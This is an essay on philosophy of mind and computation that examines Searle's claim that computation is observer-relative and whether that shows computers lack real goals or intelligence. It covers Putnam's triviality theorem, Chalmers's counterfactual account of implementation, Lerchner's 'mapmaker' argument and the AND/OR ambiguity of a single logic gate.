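# Can computers have goals and intelligence if computation depends on an observer?

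## What "observer-relative" means, and the other terms of the question

The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) argued that an electronic process is a computation only because somebody interprets it or uses it as one. From this, he and others after him concluded that computers have no intelligence or motives of their own. Some critics reject the claim about computation, while others think that little follows from it about goals.

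A heating controller illustrates the dispute. Suppose it keeps a room between 18 and 20 °C. When the temperature falls below 18, a relay (an electrical switch) closes and the boiler runs. When the temperature rises above 20, the relay opens and the boiler stops. In between, the relay stays as it was. Nobody doubts any of this, and an engineer could confirm it with a thermometer and a voltmeter. We could also say that the controller computes whether to heat the room, and that its goal is a room at 18 to 20 °C. The dispute is over whether these two further descriptions report facts about the controller or are only our way of talking about it.

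### Observer-relative and observer-independent

Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, calls a feature observer-independent if it exists whatever anyone thinks about it, and observer-relative if its existence depends on people's attitudes. Mountains, molecules, mass and photosynthesis are observer-independent, while money, marriage, property and government are observer-relative. A twenty-dollar bill has both kinds of features, because the chemistry of its paper and ink is observer-independent, but it is money only if people think it is and intend it to be. In earlier work, Searle made a related distinction between "brute facts" about the physical world and "institutional facts" that hold only by human agreement (Quillette, 2025).

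Searle's rough test is to ask whether the fact could have existed if there had never been any conscious agents. The earth would still have attracted the moon, but nobody would have been married. He calls the test rough because it gives the wrong result for minds. A person's belief that a piece of paper is a twenty-dollar bill could not exist without a conscious agent. It is still observer-independent, because the person has the belief whether or not anyone else thinks so. On Searle's account, observer-relative facts always rest on observer-independent ones, namely the attitudes of the people who treat or use things in certain ways.

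A fact is observer-relative only if it depends on how people regard something. That a banknote is money is such a fact, because banknotes would cease to be money if everybody ceased to regard them as money. Artefacts such as heating controllers depend on people in a different way, because people have to build them. A controller's relay would still close in the cold even if everybody forgot what the box on the wall was for.

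Statements about observer-relative things can still be matters of fact rather than opinion. Searle explains this by distinguishing two senses of "objective". A statement is epistemically objective if people can find out whether it is true without consulting anyone's tastes. "Rembrandt was born in 1606" meets this test, but "Rembrandt was a better painter than Rubens" does not. A thing is ontologically objective if it exists independently of anyone's attitudes and feelings, as a mountain does but a pain does not. A statement can be epistemically objective even if what it describes is not ontologically objective. For example, it is an epistemically objective fact that a certain piece of paper is a twenty-dollar bill, and anyone who denies it is mistaken, although human attitudes are part of what makes it true. Searle remarks that the social sciences could not exist without epistemically objective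 facts of this kind.

If computation turned out to be observer-relative, a bank's computer would still have computed the balance of an account, just as the balance really is money, and someone who said that it had computed the phases of the moon would be wrong. The only consequence would be that what the machine computed depends on people interpreting and using it.

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information whose book Searle had reviewed harshly, thought this division too crude. In an exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books in 2014, he argued that whether something is food depends on both the substance and the organism that eats it, yet no opinion can turn sand into food. Floridi called such phenomena relational, and he counted the information in a train timetable among them. Searle replied that the information in books, computers and temperature gauges is observer-relative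 and derives from conscious minds. Sugar would have fed bacteria in a world without conscious agents, so by Searle's own test this fact is observer-independent, and the food example does not overturn his distinction. But the example does show that a fact can be a relation between two things, neither of which is an interpreter. The voltage in the controller's sensor is related in this way to the temperature of the room, whether or not anybody reads it.

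### Computation, symbols and implementation

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, Searle takes his definition of computation from the mathematician Alan Turing. A Turing machine works on a tape divided into squares. It can rewrite a 0 as a 1 or a 1 as a 0, and shift the tape one square left or right. Each instruction in its program gives a condition and the action to take when that condition holds. Computation in this sense is the manipulation of symbols according to rules.

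A symbol is a physical thing that counts as an instance of a type, such as 0 or 1. Its vehicle is the physical state that carries it, and its content is what it stands for, if anything. Syntax covers the types and the rules for manipulating them, such as "replace 0 by 1". Semantics covers what the types stand for, such as "boiler on" for 1. Almost anything can be a vehicle. Searle cites the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, who lists cogs, flowing water and transistors as possible materials, and the philosopher Ned Block, who describes electrical gates in which 4 volts count as a 1 and 7 volts as a 0. Block says that this choice is conventional. A labelling is an assignment of symbols to physical states, like Block's.

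Philosophers disagree about whether computation needs semantics as well as syntax. Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, holds that it does. In his view, laptops and nervous systems compute because they have certain semantic properties, while stomachs, hurricanes and rocks do not compute because they lack them. *Does Computation Require Representation?* (2015) argues against such views by pointing out that a programmer can have a computer alphabetise strings of letters that mean nothing. A defender of semantics might answer that the machine's internal states still represent the letters. Searle's argument about observers starts from syntax alone, so it does not depend on who is right.

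The mathematical theory of computation is about abstract machines, which have no voltage and no temperature. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains, the relation between such a machine and a physical system is not part of that theory and needs an account of its own. The name for the relation is implementation. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, begins with a simple version of the definition. Let f be a mapping that pairs each physical state of a system with a state of the abstract machine. The system implements the machine over a stretch of time if the following holds for the states it passes through:

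if physical state p causes physical state p′, then the program's rules take f(p) to f(p′).

In other words, what causes what in the hardware has to mirror what follows what in the program.

The heating controller can be mapped to an abstract machine with two states, 0 and 1, and two rules: the input "cold" takes it from 0 to 1, and the input "hot" takes it from 1 to 0. Otherwise it stays where it is. The mapping f pairs the open relay with 0 and the closed relay with 1. Chalmers's simple version is for machines without inputs, so the inputs need a pairing too: sensor voltages for temperatures below 18 °C count as "cold", and those for temperatures above 20 °C count as "hot". When the room cools to 17.5 °C, the relay goes from open (p) to closed (p′). Since f(p) is 0 and f(p′) is 1, this change matches the rule for "cold". When the room reaches 20.5 °C, the relay opens, which matches the rule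 for "hot". Under this mapping, the controller implements the two-state machine.

It is a physical fact that the relay closes below 18 °C, but treating the closed relay as a 1 looks more like a choice. We could pair the closed relay with 0 and the open relay with 1, and the same box would then implement a machine that goes from 1 to 0 in the cold. How freely we can choose f matters a good deal, and Chalmers later tightens the definition because the simple version counts far too many things as implementations.

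Searle uses the thermostat as one of his examples. He says that something is a thermostat because of a physical effect it produces, but is a computer because 0s and 1s are assigned to its states. If he is right, "it regulates the temperature" and "it computes" are different kinds of statements, even when both describe the same device.

### The Chinese Room and the later claim about syntax

In his best-known argument, which came earlier, Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English (*Minds, brains, and programs*, 1980). The rules tell him which shapes to give back in response to which other shapes. Without his knowing it, the people outside treat the shapes they send in as questions and the shapes he returns as answers, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. In Scientific American in 1990, he explained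 that the rule book is the program, the baskets of symbols are the data base, and he is the computer. He has everything that a program could give a computer, yet he does not understand a word of Chinese. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because the syntax of symbols does not supply their semantics, or as he later put it, semantics is not intrinsic to syntax. His target was "strong AI", the view that the right program by itself gives a machine a mind. He accepted that machines can think, since he counted brains as machines.

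In the Chinese Room argument, Searle took for granted that the man and the computer are at least manipulating symbols. He withdrew that concession in his 1990 address, making what he called a separate point, that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics", and adding that he should have seen it ten years earlier. Nothing in the physics of a voltage makes it a 1. In his 1980 paper he had already hinted at this, saying that the information in the room is solely in the eyes of the programmers and interpreters, who could treat what goes into and out of his stomach as information if they liked. Preston, a commentator on both arguments, points out that the later one concedes less, because if it is right, nobody could discover that a thing computes unless someone had given it that role.

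The two claims need separate answers. A common reply to the Chinese Room is that the whole system, including the rule book and scraps of paper, understands Chinese even though the man does not. Even if this reply is correct, it does not settle whether the shapes in the room would be symbols if nobody took them as symbols. Conversely, a proof that computation is a physical fact would not give the man any understanding of Chinese.

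### What "computers achieve goals" can mean

People who argue about whether computers achieve goals often mean different things by the claim. It can mean that a machine brings about an outcome that somebody wants. A spring-driven kitchen timer does this when it rings after ten minutes, even though only the cook has the goal.

A stronger claim is that a machine's behaviour is goal-directed, meaning that it tends towards an outcome and adjusts when something interferes. The heating controller shows this in a small way. If someone opens a window in January, the boiler runs for longer, and if twenty guests arrive, it stops sooner. Nobody has to want the outcome at the time. If the owners move away and leave the power on, the controller will keep the empty house at 18 to 20 °C.

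Saying that the machine has a goal of its own is a further claim. Such a goal would have to be more than an as-if goal, which we ascribe as a manner of speaking when we say that water seeks the sea, and more than a derived goal, which a thing has only because a maker or user gave it one. People disagree about this even in the case of the controller. The computer scientist John McCarthy was willing to ascribe beliefs to thermostats. Searle replied that a real belief has a content and conditions under which it is satisfied, that it can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, and that a "hunk of metal on the wall" is not a candidate for having one. He thought we talk as though it were because our tools are extensions of our purposes. His reply also applies to goals, because he classes desires and intentions with beliefs as states directed at something in the world, a feature that philosophers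 call intentionality.

Searle objected to the idea that machines could have goals of their own. In 2014 he reviewed *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of machines more capable than people. As quoted in The Hedgehog Review (2014), Searle found it easy to imagine a conscious mind programming robots to kill every human in sight, but thought it unrealistic that computers would set out to do so from their own beliefs and desires. So he granted that a machine can carry out its maker's purpose, and he did not deny in that passage that the robots could adjust their behaviour as their victims fled. The ambiguity in "goal" also affects "intelligence", which one influential definition equates with the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

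None of these claims is about whether a machine is conscious, meaning that it has experiences. An observer could check that a timer rings, or that a controller compensates for an open window, without considering consciousness. But Searle did connect consciousness to a machine's own goals. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, quotes him as writing that malicious motivation in a machine could not be real without consciousness. Hibbard answers that the danger of artificial intelligence is in its behaviour, and that consciousness is irrelevant to it. That is a fair point about danger, but it does not answer Searle's claim about real motivation.

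Searle's link between motivation and consciousness needs an argument, because it is not obvious that the mental capacities in question always occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that someone who rejects Searle's link between understanding and consciousness could hold that a program produces understanding without consciousness, or that a robot has the consciousness, desires and beliefs of a dog without understanding language. Neither is a case of desire without any experience. Whether such a case is possible depends on what makes something a goal.

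## The argument that computers have no goals or intelligence of their own

In his 1990 address, Searle argued that nothing is a computer by virtue of its physics alone. In his 2014 review of books by Bostrom and Floridi, he concluded that computers have no intelligence or motivation. Most of his reasoning for this conclusion is in the address, although he says almost nothing there about goals.

### The carburettor and the wall

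In the address, Searle asked whether the brain is a digital computer. He set aside two related questions, because he thought the Chinese Room had already shown that a mind is not a program, and he accepted that a computer can simulate a brain, just as it can simulate the weather. He focused instead on a view he called cognitivism, which holds that the brain's processes are computations even if a mind needs something more. Cognitivists expected scientists to discover these computations, much as they had discovered that the heart pumps blood. Searle used ordinary computers mainly as a contrast. He assumed that they compute for their users, and he asked how a brain could compute when it has no user.

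He started from a claim cognitivists liked to make, that one can build a computer out of almost anything. Block had described logic gates worked by cats, mice and cheese, and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had imagined pigeons trained to implement a Turing machine by pecking. Cognitivists saw nothing odd in this, because a carburettor can also be made of different materials, such as brass or steel.

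Searle replied that nobody says you can make a carburettor out of pigeons. A carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect, the mixing of fuel with air, and pigeons can't do that. By the textbook definition, however, something is a computer if we can assign 0s and 1s to its states so that the changes from state to state follow a program. The definition requires no particular physical effect, only that the physics allow this assignment.

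Searle drew two consequences from this and thought both might be disastrous for cognitivism. One is that everything is a digital computer, since we can describe anything in 0s and 1s. He said the wall behind him was implementing WordStar, a word-processing program, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall had the same formal structure as the program. A big enough wall would implement every program, including any that the brain implements. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had published a proof of a similar result two years earlier. If brains are computers only in the sense that everything is, then calling them computers does not explain how they produce thought.

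The other consequence, which Searle called worse, is his claim that syntax is not intrinsic to physics. The claim does not depend on the wall example. Searle said that results like the wall follow from a deeper point, that "syntax" does not name a physical feature as "mass" and "gravity" do. Readers often take the claim to rest on the wall instead. A teaching page from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, for example, reconstructs the address as arguing that we can view anything as a manipulator of symbols, and therefore syntax is not intrinsic to physics. A definition of computation that excluded walls would defeat that version of the argument.

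### What a stricter definition would change

Searle conceded that a stricter definition could probably avoid the result that everything is a computer. He said that we should respect the view of programmers and engineers, who regard this result as a quirk of Turing's definitions. He also mentioned unpublished work by Brian Smith, Vinod Goel and John Batali, which suggested that a more realistic definition would emphasise causal relations among the program's states, a mechanism that people can program and control, and a setting in the real world. A wall meets these standards poorly, because nobody can type on it or change the program it is supposedly running.

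Searle denied that such restrictions would help the cognitivist. We might discover chair-shaped objects in nature that people could sit on, but we could not discover that they functioned as chairs, except relative to agents who used or regarded them as chairs. Similarly, scientists might find a pattern of events in Searle's brain with the same structure as vi, the text editor on his computer. In Searle's view, his brain would be running vi only relative to somebody who interpreted the pattern that way.

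A stricter definition of computation would still distinguish the heating controller from the wall. The relay closes because the sensor is cold and would have stayed open if the sensor had been warm, so the controller has the causal relations the definition requires. On Searle's view, this shows only that the controller is suitable for someone to treat as a computer, just as a flat rock at knee height is suitable to sit on.

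A cognitivist might give up talk of symbols and say that a computer is a system with distinct physical states and regular transitions between them, for which 0s and 1s are a convenient shorthand. Searle answered that a physical state is a computational state only relative to a "role, function, or interpretation" that somebody assigns to it, and concluded that we assign computational states to the physics rather than find them there. This is the weakest step in the address, because he treats role and interpretation alike. It is plausible that only people can give a closed relay an interpretation. But the relay also has a role, in the sense that cold closes it and its closing makes the boiler run, and an engineer can discover that role without assigning anything.

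Searle also considered an attempt to remove the observer by breaking a task into smaller ones. A computer can multiply six by eight by repeated addition, and it can add by converting the numbers to binary and applying simple rules to the digits. The lowest-level steps, such as "print a zero" or "erase a one", are so simple that they seem to need no intelligent agent to carry them out. Searle replied that somebody still has to interpret the states at that level as zeros and ones. He said cognitivists admit that nothing in the circuit is really multiplication, and he argued that nothing in it is really a zero either. The user does the interpreting for a computer bought from a shop, but for the brain, he said, cognitivists have to imagine a homunculus, a little man inside the head who reads the symbols.

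### From the calculator to the superintelligent machine

In the 2014 review, Searle applied the point about shop-bought computers to the machines that Bostrom feared. When Turing wrote about computing machinery, "computer" ordinarily meant a person who did calculations. The word was later applied to machines, and Searle thought that its sense had changed. When he adds 2 and 2 himself, he argued, the computation is "observer independent, intrinsic, original, and real", whereas his pocket calculator goes through a sequence of electrical states that somebody interprets as a sum. Searle therefore held that computation is observer-relative except when conscious human beings carry it out. The blog post *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017) quotes this passage of the review at length.

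*Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, quotes Searle as saying that superintelligent computers have "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He added that people build them to act as though they had a psychology, but nothing psychological corresponds to the behaviour. He had said much the same about rules in 1990, arguing that a person doing long division consciously follows the steps, while a machine behaves exactly as if it were following them.

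The calculator differs from the superintelligent machine. A calculator's display shows the answer to a sum only because people read the shapes on it as numbers, but much of what a machine does does not depend on interpretation. A driverless car that brakes before a wall stops whether or not anybody interprets its circuits. The blog post calls Searle's argument a semantic quibble for a related reason. Its writer says that if circuits like those in our computers could produce intelligence, it would not matter what we called their operation, because the machine would be "arguing the point with us". The complaint is fair for the calculator, but it does not show that circuits can produce intelligence, which the writer only supposes for the sake of argument.

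In the review, Searle also makes an argument about causal powers that does not depend on the one about observers. He notes that an artificial heart pumps blood but a computer model of a heart does not, even if engineers used the model to design the artificial heart. He says an artificial brain would have to duplicate the causal powers by which real brains produce consciousness, and that a simulation does not do this. He allows that something other than nerve tissue might have those powers, just as a pump need not contain muscle. The blog post's writer thinks this is the real issue, and asks how much of the brain's biochemistry is essential.

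The comparison with hearts does not depend on whether computation is observer-relative. Even if running a program were as much a physical fact as digestion, Searle could still say that it is the wrong physical fact to produce a mind. To conclude that machines also lack motivation, he relies on his further claim that real motivation requires consciousness. His conclusion about machines could therefore hold even if his argument about observers fails, but he would have to defend it on these other grounds.

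### Lerchner's mapmaker

Alexander Lerchner presented a new version of the argument in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (March 2026). He argues that computation depends on an "experiencing cognitive agent" and therefore cannot produce experience. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, which lists the paper on its website, but IBTimes UK reported in *DeepMind Scientist's Paper Claims AI Can Simulate Consciousness* that the paper carries a disclaimer that its conclusions are not his employer's position.

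Lerchner starts from the simple definition of implementation, in which a mapping pairs physical states with abstract ones. He argues that the abstract states are concepts in somebody's mind. An organism forms the concept "red" by seeing many red things and extracting what those experiences have in common. A computer program can sort images into groups by colour without being told how, but Lerchner says that it has only found a dense region in a space of numbers. In his view, it does not have the concept because it has never experienced the colour.

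If the abstract states are concepts and concepts exist only in beings with experience, then the mapping from voltages to concepts must belong to the being that has the concepts, not to the machine. Lerchner calls this being the mapmaker. He avoids the word "observer" because it suggests someone who only looks on, whereas a mapmaker has to form the concepts and then choose physical tokens for them. Preston had also argued that "observer" is misleading, because observing a thing creates very few of its properties.

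Lerchner agrees that physics alone can put digital hardware into distinct states, as when a transistor settles at a stable 5 volts. He calls this discretisation and distinguishes it from alphabetisation, the assignment of such states to a fixed set of symbols. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical event, but it doesn't change the computation if the mapmaker counts both voltages as the same symbol. He says the same of neural networks. People describe their internal states as continuous, but the hardware stores them as floating-point numbers, each a symbol from a finite set. He accepts that cameras and arms connect a robot's symbols to things in the world, but argues that engineers still had to decide what would count as a symbol.

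Lerchner's main example is a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. Depending on the key used to read it, the series is a melody, the same melody backwards, a stream of share prices, or noise. Lerchner says that nothing in the voltages favours any of these readings. The example is more persuasive about content than about syntax, because anyone who thinks that computation needs only syntax can say that the device performs one computation, which people may use for music or for finance. The noise reading is harder to answer this way, because Lerchner gets it by dividing the voltages into a different set of symbols.

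He concludes that functionalists about consciousness have the order of things wrong. They suppose that physics gives rise to computation, and that computation of the right kind gives rise to consciousness:

physics → computation → consciousness

Lerchner replaces this with:

physics → consciousness → concepts → computation

Certain physical processes produce experience, beings with experience form concepts, and only then can they assign symbols to physical states. Computation depends on that assignment, so it can't explain the consciousness that makes the assignment possible.

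If every computation needs a conscious mapmaker, computation can't have produced the first conscious minds. It is less clear that this rules out a conscious computer. Human engineers are already conscious, so they might, without any circularity, assign symbols to a machine's states and thereby build something that also has experiences. Lerchner rejects this possibility with a separate claim, that a machine's voltages cause everything it does, regardless of what the symbols stand for.

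Later papers disagree about how much Lerchner has shown. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) grants that symbols assigned from outside depend on an observer, but argues that his stronger conclusion, that computation presupposes consciousness, needs a further premise. Bishop (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, traces Lerchner's claims to Searle and several others and defends the view that computation depends on an observer. He argues that to call something a computation, we have to choose what counts as a state, where the system ends and how to map its states to symbols, and that the physical facts alone do not settle these choices.

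Lerchner's conclusion is narrower than Searle's. He denies that any algorithm can produce experience, but not that machines can become extremely capable. He expects artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, to be "a highly sophisticated, non-sentient tool". He does not rule out a conscious artefact, provided its consciousness comes from its physical constitution rather than its program. The paper contains no separate argument that machines lack goals. Near the end, Lerchner asks scientists to distinguish "simulated agency" from the physical instantiation of a subject, so he probably regards a machine's agency as imitation. But a reader could reject that remark and still accept everything he says about experience.

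His account of concepts implies that a machine without experience does not think in his sense, however well it performs, because he describes thinking as recombining concepts that come from experience. He is still willing to apply the phrase "general intelligence" to the machine, so he evidently does not take general intelligence to require this kind of thinking.

### The argument in four premises

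Searle did not set out the route from his 1990 thesis to his 2014 conclusion in numbered steps. What follows is a reconstruction:

1. Computation is observer-relative.
2. A computer has whatever goals and intelligence it has only by virtue of computing.
3. What holds only by virtue of something observer-relative is itself observer-relative.
4. Real goals and intelligence are observer-independent.

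Therefore, computers have no real goals or intelligence.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts all four premises has to accept the conclusion. Premises 1 to 3 imply that any goal a computer had would be observer-relative, like the value of a banknote, and premise 4 rules out real goals being observer-relative.

**Computation is observer-relative.** Searle states this premise in 1990 and again in 2014, with his exception for conscious human beings. Lerchner also states it, in terms of the mapmaker. The biologist John Maynard Smith questioned it in 1990, when he answered a letter from Searle in The New York Review of Books. He pointed out that being describable in computational terms does not make a thing a computer. We can use a computer to simulate digestion or an aeroplane landing, but we cannot use a digestive tract to simulate aeroplanes. The difference seems to be in what the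 two things can do. Searle could reply that he had already allowed for stricter definitions, and that being fit for use as a computer does not make a thing a computer.

That reply is hard to reconcile with Searle's letter, where he writes that an object is a symbol only insofar as some agent uses it, or could use it, as a symbol. The 2014 review similarly refers to an "actual or possible consciousness" that can interpret the process. If possible use is enough, computation begins to look observer-independent, because what a thing could be used for depends largely on its physical make-up. A flat rock would still have been fit to sit on if there had never been any conscious agents, so its fitness for sitting counts as observer-independent by Searle's own rough test. If actual use is required, as his remarks about chairs suggest, the premise is safer, but he must then explain whose use counts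 when a machine runs unattended for a year.

**A computer has its goals and intelligence only by virtue of computing.** Searle needs this premise but does not state it. He did not have to when he argued against strong AI, because his opponents claimed that the right program was enough for a mind. Bostrom's warning does not depend on that claim. Searle's own position also allows exceptions to the premise. In the 1990 letter, he denied having shown that "a computer can't be conscious". He said he had shown only that running a program is not sufficient for having a mind, and he allowed that a different physical medium might have the same causal powers as a brain. A computer made of such a medium would have its mind by virtue of those powers, whatever program it ran. In the interview *John Searle*, Almond (2009) asked him whether a computer can think, and Searle began by saying that it depends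 on what one means by "computer" and "think".

The heating controller gives a more direct reason to doubt the argument. It regulates the temperature because of its sensor, its relay and the boiler. If having a goal means regulating something in this way, the controller has its goal whether or not anyone counts the closed relay as a 1. Searle could answer that regulating a temperature is not enough for having a goal, but that is a claim about goals, and the claim that computation depends on an observer would not support it. The doubt is harder to defend for a chess program, because moves and checkmates exist only where people play chess.

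**What holds only by virtue of something observer-relative is itself observer-relative.** Searle does not state this as a general principle, but he needs it to get from the observer-relativity of computation to a conclusion about goals. It is plausible for what consists in something observer-relative, but false for what is merely caused by it. Suppose that a woman has a million dollars. Money is observer-relative, and her being rich consists in having it, so her being rich is observer-relative too. She is also well fed, because she can afford good food. Her money helped to cause this, but being well fed is a condition of her body, and she would still be well fed if everybody stopped believing in dollars tomorrow.

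For the argument to be valid, Searle must use "by virtue of" in the same sense in premise 2. Premise 2 then means that a computer's goals would have to consist in its computing, and that it is not enough for the electrical processes we call computing to cause them. This is a much stronger claim, and someone who thinks a machine's goals consist in how its behaviour adjusts to obstacles will reject it, even if the adjustments depend on a very complicated program.

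**Real goals and intelligence are observer-independent.** This premise fits Searle's view that a person's own mental states are observer-independent, and he requires a machine's motives to be real in the same way. He needs the premise because being observer-relative doesn't make a thing unreal. Banknotes are money only relative to observers, but he never says they aren't literally money. If machines had goals only in the way that banknotes have value, it could still be an epistemically objective fact that a particular machine had a particular goal. To conclude that machines have no goals at all, Searle has to hold that goals, unlike money, cannot be observer-relative.

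Some philosophers would deny this because they think that having a goal always means being open to a certain kind of interpretation, even for humans. Others would say that the premise uses "goal" in a different sense from the one that matters in the dispute with Bostrom. According to MIRI, Bostrom is most interested in a scenario where a machine becomes very good at finding sequences of actions and choosing those that rank higher in an ordering of preferences. His definition of superintelligence leaves open whether the machine is conscious. Even if Searle is right about real goals, in his sense, such a machine could still plan and act as Bostrom describes.

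Lerchner does not use the premises about goals and intelligence, but replacing "goals and intelligence" with "experience" gives a similar argument. A computer would have experience only because it computes. Computing is observer-relative and experience is not, so computing cannot give a computer experience. It is much harder to dispute that experience is observer-independent than that goals are, because a pain hurts whether or not anyone else regards it as a pain.

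## How far computation depends on an observer

Premise 1 of the argument, that computation is observer-relative, has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, a thing's physics hardly limits what we can describe it as computing. In the weak version, its physics rules out almost all such descriptions but leaves more than one, and somebody has to choose among them. Searle's remark that his wall was running WordStar expresses the strong version, but his claim that syntax is not intrinsic to physics requires only the weak one. The main support for the strong version is a theorem by Putnam, and the simplest support for the weak version is the example of a single logic gate.

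### Putnam's theorem

In the 1960s Putnam was a leading advocate of the view that mental states are computational states. By 1988 he had given up this view, and in the appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* he published a proof that seemed to make it absurd. According to Shagrir, the proof's conclusion is that every ordinary open system realises every abstract finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine that has a limited number of states and follows rules for moving between them, like the heating controller's two-state machine. A system is open if outside influences such as light and gravity reach it.

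Suppose that an automaton has two states, A and B, and two rules: A leads to B, and B leads to A. In seven steps it runs through ABABABA. Now take a rock, watch it for seven minutes, and call its complete physical states in those minutes s1 to s7. Putnam argued that changing influences from outside keep an open system from ever returning to exactly the same state, so the seven states are all different. We can then define A and B as follows:

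A = s1 or s3 or s5 or s7

B = s2 or s4 or s6

As the rock goes from s1 to s2 to s3, it goes from A to B and back to A. All six changes follow the rules, so by the simple definition of implementation, the rock has run the program.

The same seven minutes also fit other programs. An automaton that cycles through three states runs CDECDEC, and the rock implements it if we let C be s1, s4 or s7, let D be s2 or s5, and let E be s3 or s6. The method would fail only if a physical state recurred when the program called for a different state. If s4 were the same state as s1, for instance, it would have to count as both A and B in the first grouping. Putnam therefore needed the premise that an open system is never in the same physical state twice.

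The triviality argument is that almost any physical system implements almost any computation if we may label its physical states as we please. Putnam once held that anything that realises the right automaton has a mind. Together, these claims have the bizarre consequence that a rock has a mind.

### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers replied in 1996 that the simple definition asks too little. It looks only at the states that a system happens to pass through. An implementation must also get right what would have happened on other inputs and from other states. In outline, the stricter requirement is:

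for every abstract state and every input, if the system were in a physical state that f maps to that abstract state, and it received that input, it would go to a physical state that f maps to the state the rules prescribe.

Putnam's rock does not meet this requirement. If somebody had kicked the rock in the third minute, it would have entered a state that the mapping does not assign to either A or B. The heating controller meets the requirement because the relay that closes when it is cold would have stayed open if it had been warm.

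Some triviality remains even so, as Chalmers himself pointed out. For example, the first automaton could have a third state, C, which leads to A. C never occurs in the run ABABABA, but an implementation must now also be able to go through the right states if it starts in C. A watch with a small dial on its side meets this requirement. When the dial is at 1, we label the successive ticks A, B, A, B and so on. When the dial is at 2, we label the first tick C and the following ones A, B, A, B and so on. The watch ticks reliably, so it would have gone from C to A if someone had set the dial to 2 at the start. In the same way, any object with one part that changes reliably and another part that stays where we set it implements every automaton that has no inputs.

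Chalmers took this to show that automata of that kind are too simple to tell us much about the things that implement them. He turned to automata whose states have several components, as a computer's memory has many cells, and required each component to match a separate part of the physical system. He concluded that implementing an automaton of a suitable class places "a very strong constraint" on a system. To implement WordStar by this standard, the wall would need a great many separate parts, each of which would have changed exactly as the program prescribes if someone had pressed a different key.

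Even on this definition, nearly every physical system computes something. A lamp has two states, and its switch takes it from one to the other. Coelho Mollo, in *Against Computational Perspectivalism*, distinguishes this limited claim from the unlimited claim that every physical system computes every function. He thinks only the unlimited claim makes computation trivial, because on the limited one a lamp still computes much less than a laptop. Some philosophers want to exclude the lamp as well, for reasons related to the purposes of machines. But if Chalmers's requirement is correct, the strong version of premise 1 fails even if the lamp counts as a computer.

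### Schweizer's defence of free labelling

Schweizer rejects this requirement in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*. He defends the simple definition and welcomes the result that a physical system can easily count as computing. He is an anti-realist about computation in physical systems, meaning he thinks no fact about a thing makes it a genuine implementation rather than a spurious one. He compares computers with tables, which, unlike water, are not a natural kind. A thing either meets the criteria for being a table or does not, but the criteria come from human practices, and nothing in the arrangement of its matter makes it a table.

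Schweizer rejects Chalmers's demand for causal connections, citing people who compute by hand. For example, a person can follow a Turing machine's instructions with pencil and paper, redrawing the tape at each step, and turn two strokes into three. No drawing causes the next one, yet Turing started from this case of people computing by hand. Schweizer returned to the subject in 2019 and compared such computation to the logic proofs he marks for students. He checks whether each line follows from the rules, without considering what happened in the student's brain.

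The example shows that the marks on the paper need not cause one another directly, but it does not show that causes are irrelevant, because the person is also part of the system. If the third drawing had been different, the person would have made a different fourth drawing, and we could test this by secretly altering a stroke. Schweizer answers that we currently have no hope of describing a person's rule-following as a physical regularity. That may be true, but we can establish that one drawing depends on another without understanding how.

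Schweizer's second objection concerns the inputs a device was never given. No physical device can handle all the inputs that an abstract machine can, because every device has limited memory and time. For example, a pocket calculator that takes six digits cannot add a million to a million. Schweizer sees no principled way to decide how many inputs a device must be able to get right, from a single run to infinitely many, and concludes that we draw the line to suit our purposes.

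This is a good reason not to say that the calculator implements addition for all numbers, but a weaker reason to think that what it does implement is up to us. If it accepts whole numbers from 0 to 999,999, someone could enter a trillion different pairs, and for each pair there is a fact about what the display would show. Addition within that range is a definite function, whereas the corresponding range for Putnam's rock is a single run.

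In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) relies on single runs. He argues that over a finite stretch of time every open system implements the trace of an automaton, meaning the sequence of states the automaton goes through in one execution. He does not defend Putnam's full conclusion. Schweizer adds that Bishop later extended the method to any finite set of alternative runs chosen beforehand. That extension resembles the watch with its dial, and the natural answer to it is an account that requires separate parts for separate components.

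Schweizer distinguishes computers from rocks by how useful they are to us. To map a program onto a rock, we must already know both the run of the program and the states of the rock, so we learn nothing new from it. With a computer, we set up the initial state, wait, and read off a result that nobody knew. Usefulness this reliable needs an explanation, and Schweizer's is that engineers built the machine so that its fine causal structure corresponds to the structure of the program. This correspondence is hard to describe as a mere convention, and it is what Chalmers meant by implementation.

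### One gate, two truth tables

Chalmers's requirement does not resolve an ambiguity in the simplest parts of a digital circuit. Suppose a gate has two inputs, each at either 0 volts (low) or 5 volts (high). Its output is high when both inputs are high and low otherwise. Which logical function the gate computes depends on which voltage we count as 1.

| Voltages: inputs → output | High is 1, low is 0: AND | High is 0, low is 1: OR |
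|---|---|---|
| low, low → low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high → low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low → low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high → high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The middle column is the truth table for AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. The right-hand column is the truth table for OR, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 0. Both columns correctly describe the same gate.

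It doesn't help to ask what would have happened on other inputs, because the table already covers every input there is. The rows that are not happening now are the counterfactuals, and both labellings get all of them right. They have to, since the second labelling only exchanges the two names throughout. If a device computes the function g under one labelling, then under the reversed labelling it computes

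g′(x, y) = NOT g(NOT x, NOT y).

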